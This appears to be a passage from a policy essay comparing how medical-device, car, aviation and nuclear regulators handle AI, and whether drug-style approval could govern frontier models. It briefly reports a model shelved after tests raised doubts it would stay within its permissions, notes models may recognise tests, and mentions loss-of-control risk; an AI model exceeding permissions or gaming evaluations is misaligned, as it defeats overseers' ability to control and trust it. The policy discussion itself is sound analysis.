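Licensing also affects which products companies develop. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, it won't apply for a licence, even if the pesticide is safe. A large company with a widely sold product can afford the tests more easily. Huber thought this helped to explain why nuclear plants kept getting bigger and pesticides less specific. David Sacks similarly says that audits of AI models would favour the largest developers.

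Huber's argument is a good reason to compare a new product with what people would otherwise use. A new drug with some dangerous side effects may still be safer than the old one. Huber's argument and Wansley's complaint that regulators act on new dangers too late can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they describe different laws. Congress has required a licence in advance for drugs and reactors, so an agency can block a new one just by remaining unconvinced. Without such a requirement, as with early steamboats and swaps, a new product can spread until somebody proves that it does harm.

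Congress has not required a licence for frontier models, so Wansley's worry is currently more pressing for AI in the United States. Huber's would become more important if Congress set up an approval agency. Both problems could exist at once if the government blocked some models through other powers, as it did with export controls in June 2026, and left the rest alone.

The sample is also small and not random. Historians write more about industries with famous accidents or inventions, so six cases can't show how often novelty claims are right. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* raises the same difficulty about drawing lessons from nuclear history, which happened only once. Nobody can rerun the 1990s with reporting rules for swaps to see whether AIG survives. Adding up the "yes" scores in the table doesn't give the probability that an industry is right, because a single "no" can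 matter more than five other answers if it means nothing would prevent a serious accident.

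## How have regulators handled AI inside industries they already govern?

Regulators of medical devices, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have coped best with AI that does one job and changes only in planned ways. The FDA can now approve some changes to medical software in advance, but it has not settled how to test a device that can give almost any answer. Federal car safety rules have required a brake pedal even in cars with no human driver, but they have not set any test of how well the software drives.

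### Medical software that learns

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that reads X-rays, like a frequently updated chatbot, is hard to fit under this rule because it can improve with every new batch of images, and retraining may alter millions of parameters at once.

Early developers avoided the problem by locking their software so that it did not learn in use. One example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. The next year the agency suggested approving certain changes ahead of time, in what it called a predetermined change control plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020.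 Congress did not authorise them until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Suppose a company sells software that spots collapsed lungs on X-rays. A plan would work like this:

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol covering where the new data will come from, how it will retrain the software, what scores the new version must reach and how it will inform users.
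3. It assesses the risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company records the results and releases it without asking again. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

Changes not on the list go through the ordinary rules. The law also limits gradual drift. When a later product claims to be equivalent to this one, the FDA must compare it with the version originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Metal hip implants had no such safeguard, so small differences could add up.

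The plan now depends on the company foreseeing what kinds of change it will make and on the agreed tests catching a bad version, rather than on the product staying the same. Both assumptions are reasonable for X-ray software, because doctors can establish whether a lung has collapsed. They are less reasonable for a device built on another company's language model, which that company may change without warning.

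### Generative AI devices

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a possible exception. In December 2025 the agency cleared a product from UpDoc that converses through a language model but follows a fixed underlying protocol. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative device.

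On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which accepted part of the claim that AI is too different for existing safety rules. Testers of medical software usually try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. For generative devices, the agency wrote, the possible range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Stoica says much the same about AI agents.

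The paper sorts the functions of a device along two axes. One is how independently the device acts, from giving information, through telling the user what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics gives examples from the paper:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user what to do | Use hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash | Go, or don't go, to hospital with chest pain |
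| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not make its device count as safer by adding "talk to your doctor". Sending everybody to hospital would also count as a failure.

Because a device can't be tested on every possible input, the FDA suggests testing its competence somewhat as examiners test a doctor's. The device would first take standard tests of whether it recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers when a question is reworded. The company would then check it in more realistic conditions. For example, it might run the device in a hospital without showing staff the answers, or have actors play patients. Only some devices would need a full clinical study. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes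 be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, including no care at all. That would answer part of Huber's complaint that regulators ignore what people lose without a new product.

A good score on a medical exam is weaker evidence about a language model than about a doctor, at least until studies show how well models' scores predict their performance with patients. Medical exams are useful partly because a person who can answer hard questions can usually handle easier ones, and because years of supervised practice follow. A language model may pass a hard exam and then make a mistake no student would make. It may also have seen the exam questions in training, a danger the FDA acknowledges.

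In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the new vocabulary mostly renames checks that device makers already carry out. Lenz thinks it is harder to decide how a company should define acceptable performance when outputs vary, and the FDA does not answer that question.

Changes are also harder to control. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device may change through its maker's updates, the evolution of its model, or actions by the underlying model's supplier. A change control plan could cover some of these changes. The FDA would judge the finished device rather than the model inside it, but it suggests letting model developers file confidential information that device makers could refer to. Makers of drug capsules already do something similar. Filing would be voluntary, though, and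 a company that sells its model to millions of customers may have little reason to do it.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. A pilot called TEMPO goes further, exempting participants from authorisation before sale while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy by phone with an AI voice. The exemption at least produces evidence, but patients bear the early risk.

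### What the commenters wanted

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supported the two axes but wanted clearer criteria for placing a device on them. It feared that a small difference in position could lead to a large difference in regulation. It also rejected the idea of general "competency" and preferred tests of specific tasks. Such tests make sense for a device with specific tasks, but a device that answers any medical question will face tasks that the tests don't cover.

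The Chamber also opposed treating tools for patients as riskier by default. A tool that prepares a patient for an appointment is safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today because a doctor will check the first tool's output. The Chamber's argument therefore supports the FDA's concern that patients often can't spot a mistake themselves.

Doctors mostly worried about who would be responsible. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and still support innovation. Groups representing health providers wanted developers held accountable for generative AI medical devices, since developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Holding developers accountable would also spare doctors some liability.

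Patients' groups have asked for more information and wider oversight. When the FDA sought views on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. At a 2024 advisory meeting, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano said patients had no idea where AI was being used in their care, MedTech Dive reported. Patients can hardly report a software failure if they don't know software was involved. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants the government to oversee even chatbots that aren't marketed for health.

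In a separate proposal in a medical journal, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb called on Congress to write specific rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these tools should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. Replacing the commercial rules in this way makes some sense because a hospital can watch its own software closely, but the protection would depend on the hospital doing so.

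The medical device industry has not generally claimed that its AI is too different for existing rules. In January 2025 its lobby group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted them updated (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Companies that already know a regulator's rules may prefer them to new ones. The FDA has left open whether it has the legal power to do what it is considering. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's job, and in the US doctors are licensed by the states, not the FDA.

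### Cars without drivers

American carmakers do not need approval to sell a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it proves defective. NHTSA wrote many of the standards with a human driver in mind. The braking standard, for example, requires a foot pedal.

Under federal standards, a car without a pedal was illegal, however well its software drove. Waymo avoided this problem by putting its software into ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals. These cars met the standards, and would have done so even if the software drove badly, because no federal standard covered the driving.

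A company whose car lacks required equipment can apply for an exemption. It usually has to show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets the rules. It may then sell up to 2,500 a year for two years. Nuro got an exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people and so had little need for a normal windscreen. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel, and gave up on the vehicle in 2024 without getting a decision. The sales cap limits the harm if the agency is wrong, but it also makes it hard to recover the cost of designing a new car.

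NHTSA has gradually adapted the standards instead. In 2022 it changed its crash-protection rules so that a person in what used to be the driver's seat gets the same protection as a passenger. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July the agency's head said it would "absolutely" consider allowing cars without steering wheels too (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). In October it proposed new equipment rules, including cyan lights, for cars that only software can drive. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, called the proposal convenient for Tesla, though Amazon's Zoox also runs cars without steering wheels.

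These changes are easy to justify because a brake test only needs to measure whether the car stops in time, and a tester can do that without a pedal. But removing the pedal requirement doesn't check the software that now does the braking. NHTSA has a rule on its agenda that would eventually set repeatable tests of driving behaviour, but so far it plans only to ask for comments.

Britain has gone further in legislation. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company legally responsible for how each one drives. The government still has to write the detailed rules.

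### Crash reports and the Cruise case

NHTSA acted faster on reporting. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day, until the agency extended the deadline to five days in 2025. NHTSA issued the order under its existing power to investigate defects, so it did not need a new law.

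On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, a response meant to be safe, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but did not point it out. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection probably interfered. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December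 2024.

Cruise still left out the dragging, but the reporting duty made that omission an offence. California could take the cars off the road because it requires a permit for driverless cars. A reporting rule on its own would have been much weaker. The case also shows why regulators need the recordings themselves as well as a company's description of them.

Recalls have worked well for self-driving software. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet.

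### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. They grade aircraft software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and demand more evidence at the higher levels. Engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data.

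The FAA's 2024 plan for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The agency expects to handle learned systems largely by extending existing methods, and to start with uses where failures matter least. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have argued that a small network for reading airport signs could meet the current standards at level D. They later argued for level C, using two different networks that check each other. Both were research exercises, not certified products.

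The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also sorts AI by how much it does. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 works with one as a team, and Level 3 acts largely or wholly alone. According to Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, EASA published guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in a 2023 draft. It did not plan to issue Level 3 guidance until 2028. The guidance so far covers systems that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. When the two agencies set out these plans, neither had an accepted way to certify a network whose failure alone could bring down an airliner.

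Nuclear regulators make a similar distinction. American plant owners may use AI to search documents or sort maintenance reports, usually without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because this does not affect the reactor's safety systems. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began using a generative AI tool to search its records. But federal rules for existing plants let only licensed operators, and trainees under their supervision, handle the reactor's controls. The American, British and Canadian regulators jointly advised in 2024 that designers should plan for an AI component to fail and use conventional engineering to limit the damage.

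Regulators' caution probably has a downside, because a neural network might outperform existing software at some critical tasks. But aircraft and reactors already have well-understood control systems, which can stay in use while regulators wait for better evidence.

### From single-use systems to general-purpose models

These industries have repaired some working assumptions and left others broken:

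| Working assumption | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays as tested | Approve planned changes and their tests in advance | Repaired, unless a supplier changes the model |
| Tests cover the ways people use it | Test a sample of abilities, then monitor | Proposed but unproven |
| A human is driving | Rewrite equipment rules; make a company responsible | Partly repaired; no federal driving test |
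| Regulators hear about failures | Order companies to report crashes | Mostly repaired where someone can punish silence |
| Engineers can trace behaviour to requirements | Freeze the system and keep it out of critical roles | Not repaired; regulators limit use instead |

All this is good evidence against the broad claim that existing regimes can't adapt to AI. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because most of the fixes depend on the system having one job. A regulator can compare a robotaxi's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, or count the collapsed lungs that software missed, but no single error rate describes a model that writes code, gives legal advice and talks to lonely teenagers.

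A narrow system also usually has something to fall back on. A radiologist can read the X-ray, and a pilot can take over from a Level 1 assistant. A fallback can cause harm, as the Cruise car's did, but designers could at least work out what it should be. An AI agent that has already broken into a computer system has no fallback comparable to a car pulling over.

The largest gap is in who gets regulated. The FDA regulates the use of AI rather than the model, much as Andrew Ng asked, but only in products that legally count as medical devices. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, mostly through chatbots outside the FDA's control. Dangers such as help with a cyberattack may fall outside every industry regulator's authority. Even good AI rules in every existing regime would leave these uncovered.

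Some of the methods should still transfer, such as agreeing tests for routine updates in advance and penalising companies that leave facts out of an incident report. Regulators could also require developers of general-purpose AI to warn business customers before changing a model and let them keep using the old version while they test the new one. Device makers already need this because their own change control plans can't work without it.

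## Would approval before release, as for drugs, work for frontier AI?

Approval before release could work for frontier AI if it covered a few specific dangers, but no regulator could find a general-purpose model "safe" the way the FDA finds a drug safe. A law could provide much of what approval depends on, such as a definition of the product and access to the tests, but not a reliable way to measure the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has yet.

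The most careful study of the comparison is *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has also written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell examine what made approval possible in medicine and whether the same conditions hold for AI. They take no position on whether approval has been good for medicine.

### How the veto makes companies test

An American drug company tests a new molecule on animals and registers it with the FDA before giving it to people. Phase I trials check for toxic effects, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company does. The company then submits an enormous dossier, including manufacturing data and the proposed label, and the FDA uses it to decide whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency can still demand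 more trials, ask for new warnings or take the drug off the market.

Required tests and the power to refuse approval work much better together. If the FDA could only require tests, a company could report a bad result and sell the drug anyway. Without required tests, the FDA would have little evidence for deciding which drugs to refuse.

An invented example shows how the veto changes a company's behaviour. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its new product is safe. It would earn $500 million if the product is safe and lose $200 million, mostly in lawsuits, if it is dangerous. A trial that would establish which it is costs $100 million.

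- If the company sells without a trial, it can expect 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 200 = $360 million.
- If it runs the trial and sells only a safe product, it can expect 0.8 × 500 − 100 = $300 million.

So the company skips the trial. But suppose a dangerous product would also do $2 billion of damage that the company never has to pay for. Skipping the trial then costs other people an expected $400 million. If a regulator refuses untested products, the company gets $300 million with the trial and nothing without it, so it runs the trial.

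Companies also want to stay on good terms with a regulator whose approval they will need again. Drug makers earn most from their newest products, partly because patents expire. Frontier developers may depend even more on their latest models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has joined OpenAI, argues that a model earns good margins only for the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer would therefore try hard to satisfy an agency that could delay its next model.

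Companies have less incentive to finish studies of a drug once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of these promises. An AI regulator that let developers release a model first and finish the safety work later might have the same problem.

### The product and the companies behind it

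Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that made approval workable for drugs. A regulator can identify the product and the firms, tests can measure the risk, outsiders can see the testing and the development, and there are few enough firms to supervise. They also name four ways frontier AI fits badly with approval: the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread, and many parties do the work.

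A drug is a molecule, and every pharmacy sells the same one. The law helped make this product identifiable by defining when a molecule counts as new and needs its own application. An AI model is harder to identify as a single product because its developer keeps retraining it, and customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. Any of these changes can make the model more or less dangerous.

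A regulator also needs products to be alike so that it can pool evidence about them. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but a failure in one customised version of an AI model may or may not occur in the others.

A law could settle most of this for models that run on the developer's own computers. It could treat each large pre-training run as a new product, along with any later change that removes a safeguard or clearly raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. This would sometimes draw the line in the wrong place, as SB 1047's computing threshold would have done for DeepSeek R1. But unlike a drug maker with its pills, the developer controls every copy of such a model and can keep records of how it behaves.

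No definition solves the problem for open-weight models, because people who download them can alter them without telling anyone. A regulator would have to test what the model could do after a skilled person altered it, for instance by removing its safeguards. Researchers are trying to make models that resist such tampering, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how well this can work.

A model can also be dangerous before its release. A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved and harms nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or its developer could use it internally. Developers might therefore need approval earlier, before large training runs. Amodei has suggested something similar.

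The leading AI developers are as easy to identify as drug companies. It is harder to say which company should be responsible for a finished product when one trains the model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells the product to the public. The seller may know the most about how people use the product, but it often lacks the information needed to test the model properly.

Drug law makes one company, the sponsor, submit the dossier and answer for it, whether or not that company discovered the molecule. AI law could do the same and give the sponsor a right to obtain test data from its suppliers. The FDA's idea of letting model developers file confidential information for medical devices is a voluntary version of this.

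The number of firms is also manageable for now, because developing a leading model costs so much. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large companies. This is awkward for supporters of approval, since critics say it protects large companies from small ones. A government could limit the number of applicants by requiring approval only for the most capable models, but it should not do so by making approval too expensive for new companies. Cheaper training methods may increase the number of applicants anyway.

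Doctors and insurers also help drug approval work. Doctors decide who should take a drug, and insurers generally pay only for recognised products. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes creating a profession for AI by requiring engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial products. Licensed engineers might be more willing to refuse an employer who wanted to skip a test. But they would resemble the chemists who make a drug more than the doctors who prescribe it, and most people would still use AI without going through a professional.

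### Tests that measure the danger

Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. Trials usually include enough patients to estimate how common such side effects are.

AI regulators know much less. They can list some possible disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, but can't say how likely they are, a kind of uncertainty the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. There may also be disasters that nobody has thought of. When testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, they mostly look for problems they can already imagine. Financial regulators had this problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

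Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the risk of losing control of AI is significant but says experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). If they are guessing, a regulator can't set a maximum probability of losing control and check whether a model is below it.

Tests are better at answering narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a practice network. They can also find faults in a model's behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because tests had raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) reported that the company's head of safety systems thought the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still fell short in staying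 within its permissions.

Medicine also uses indirect measures. The FDA approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, although patients mainly want to live longer. A score on a hacking test could similarly stand in for the danger of a cyberattack. But the FDA can check later whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, while an AI regulator can't wait for a series of catastrophes to find out whether its tests predicted them.

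A regulator can also learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model breaks into a practice network, it clearly has the ability. A failed attempt doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or it may have recognised the test. Requiring approval could therefore stop some models shown to be dangerous, but it could not show that the approved ones were safe. The public would need to know this, because people may trust an approved model more than the tests justify.

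### What the regulator can see

A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, since hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians all take part. It must also give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, some of which the agency prepares for public release, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers, repeat the test until the score looks good and publish only the last result. The companies that signed the September accord promised independent auditors, but nobody can penalise them for withholding information.

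A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to register tests in advance, keep every result and give outside testers access. But reviewing all this would take a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the federal body that tests frontier models is small.

Development is harder to monitor than testing. Launching a new drug secretly is difficult because insurers won't pay for it and the police may seize it. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that the data centre's owner would notice. A law could therefore require developers and data centres to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report test results for the most powerful models, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. A reporting law would miss developers abroad and people who modify an existing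 model on a few chips.

A country can mostly protect its people from a dangerous drug by banning it, but banning an AI model does not stop someone abroad from using it to attack the country's hospitals. In October 2026, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

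Carpenter and Ezell agree that common rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. They add a hopeful example from medicine. Europe used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did, but it later raised its standards, even though one might have expected the United States to lower its own to compete.

### What the law made possible

Several of these conditions did not exist when the United States began to regulate drugs. Food and drug law developed alongside the science. In 1902 Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, received federal money to study how preservatives such as formaldehyde affected volunteers who ate them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how Wiley used the results to campaign for a law requiring manufacturers to prove their products safe. The 1906 Act only let the government remove bad drugs after they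 went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Meanwhile, better pharmacology and statistics made the trials the FDA wanted possible.

The registered molecule, the sponsor and the visible trial therefore exist partly because of the law. A law requiring registration and disclosure for AI would mostly settle which version to approve and what happened in the tests. Uncertainty about these fails the test of whether a difference would survive a change in the law, so it is a weak reason for a developer to say approval can't work.

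Other claims hold up, because Congress can't legislate a method for estimating how likely a model is to escape human control, or retrieve published weights from strangers' computers. It could pay for research on the first problem, and a veto over releases would give companies a reason to fund it too. In drug regulation, though, this kind of learning took decades. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn from lighter rules first, such as reporting duties, but they admit that the worst harms might happen before regulators have learned enough.

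### Hinton's case for approval

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's in October 2026. According to IT之家, he said on a podcast that a company can't sell a new drug until it convinces the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thought AI companies should face at least that requirement. He was worried about delay, and guessed that only a year or two might remain before the situation became much worse, because people were already using AI to improve AI.

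Hinton does not want AI development to stop. According to another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had recently attended a private briefing for American senators where somebody raised the idea of making companies prove that their models were safe. At present, developers mostly release a model and deal with the problems afterwards. In an earlier talk, reported in Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*, he said that only governments were powerful enough to make big companies spend significant sums on safety work.

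This is the same reasoning as in the $100 million trial example, and it is the best part of his argument. The billion dollars is a poor guide to what AI testing should cost. Most of the cost of getting a drug approved comes from the trials, which may follow thousands of patients for years. Testing a model for hacking ability requires no patients, and a billion dollars is more than some leading models cost to develop.

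Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, cites Anthropic's decision to delay the public release of its Mythos model and share it with more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their software. Anthropic made this careful decision voluntarily, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided differently. Requiring approval before release would make the less careful company wait too.

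### The cost of delay

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued against approval in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, after Kevin Hassett compared AI models with drugs. He points to beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after it went on sale in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. He says officials are blamed when an approved drug harms people, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died because a drug was delayed.

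He argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more damage, because it would hold up every use of the model at once. For example, one model that Anthropic had to withdraw during its dispute with the government was supposed to help researchers design drugs ten times faster, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026).

Chilson is right that a regulator should count lost benefits, but he overstates the likely delay by contrasting the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which people use a typical AI model. Those years include the drug's discovery and long trials on patients. The FDA itself aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Testers can run most checks on a model in days or weeks. Customers can also keep using the previous model while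 they wait, whereas a patient may have no other treatment.

Ball's point about money is harder to answer. If a model has six months before competitors overtake it, a 30-day review could make the developer lose a sixth of its best earning period. But if all developers had to wait 30 days, each model would reach customers a month later and stay ahead for about as long as before. The loss would be serious mainly if the agency reviewed some companies' models more slowly than others', or if foreign competitors did not have to wait.

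The FDA has also learned to move faster. In 1988, as Chilson mentions, more than 1,000 people protested outside the agency's headquarters to demand access to experimental AIDS treatments. In 1992 the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases on indirect evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, and asking for confirmation later. This got drugs to patients sooner, though many follow-up studies were late or never done. An AI regulator could similarly let a limited group use a model before approving general release, as OpenAI already does with its most capable models.

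### Prior restraint

Chilson also objects that requiring approval for "speech-generating tools" sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. He does not discuss the case law, which is more mixed than his essay suggests.

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, but it did not forbid every such system. It said the censor must prove that a film was unprotected speech, decide within a short, fixed time, and get a prompt ruling from a court. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code was speech but thought the government could regulate what the program did.

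These rulings would probably bar an agency from judging whether a model's opinions were acceptable. A rule that tested only whether a model could break into computers or help someone build a weapon would be more likely to survive in court. It would be easiest to defend when applied to a company selling access to a model on its own computers, and hardest when applied to someone who wanted to publish the weights. No court has settled the question for frontier models, but a veto without a deadline or a quick appeal would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

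### A formal veto or an informal one

Officials could also use approval to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA has sometimes ordered extra reviews of drugs for political reasons, and that officials would be more tempted to do this with a product that can write about politics. Yet after the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, Londoño argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system might be even worse than an FDA for AI.

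The export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it switched the models off for everyone. The company said the government relied on verbal evidence. Londoño argues that under a system set up by Congress, the government would at least have to act on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and let the company appeal.

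Ball satirised the same situation in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026). He imagines a country that has a large drug industry but no FDA, and boasts that it doesn't license drugs. When a company develops a cancer cure that kills at slightly above the effective dose, the government offers a "voluntary" safety review. The company takes the word literally and releases the drug without the review.

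Londoño still opposes drug-style approval and wants Congress to write a narrower law covering only significant risks. But his comparison weakens one common argument against approval. If the government can already stop a release by other means, rejecting a formal veto does not leave developers free to release what they like. It is more useful to compare a veto that has written standards with one that doesn't. Londoño's own complaints about the FDA suggest that written standards would not prevent every abuse, but a court could check the government's decisions against them.

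### A verdict on each condition

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier models in 2026? | Could a law create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Mostly, while the developer runs the model; not after strangers alter it | Yes for the developer's own versions |
| Identifiable firms | Yes for leading developers; less clear for companies that adapt their models | Yes, by requiring a sponsor |
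| Tests that measure risk | For some abilities, such as hacking; not for loss of control or unforeseen harms | No, but it could get companies to pay for better tests |
| Observable testing | Only as far as developers allow | Yes, with enough inspectors |
| Observable development | Large training runs are hard to hide; small modifications are not | Yes for large runs within the country |
| Manageable number of firms | Yes, for now | Partly, by covering only the most capable models |

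The best reason to keep approval narrow is that the tests are weak. An agency could refuse models that showed specific dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards, and publish its reasons. If the agency missed its deadline for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could start with a limited release, because it could still withdraw the model. That would be reckless for a dangerous open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released. The safety argument for a firm veto is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but so is the free-speech objection, and Congress could not avoid a court fight over such a veto.

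## Would certification, as for aircraft and reactors, work for frontier AI?

Aircraft and reactors have to meet numerical risk targets, and nobody can yet show that a general-purpose AI model meets one. Certification could still work for narrower claims, such as how often a model complies with one type of dangerous request. AI regulators could also borrow the methods aviation and nuclear power use for unfamiliar designs.

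### How regulators certify an aircraft

An aircraft maker lists the ways each system could fail and sorts them by their worst effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes sets these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
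| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion |

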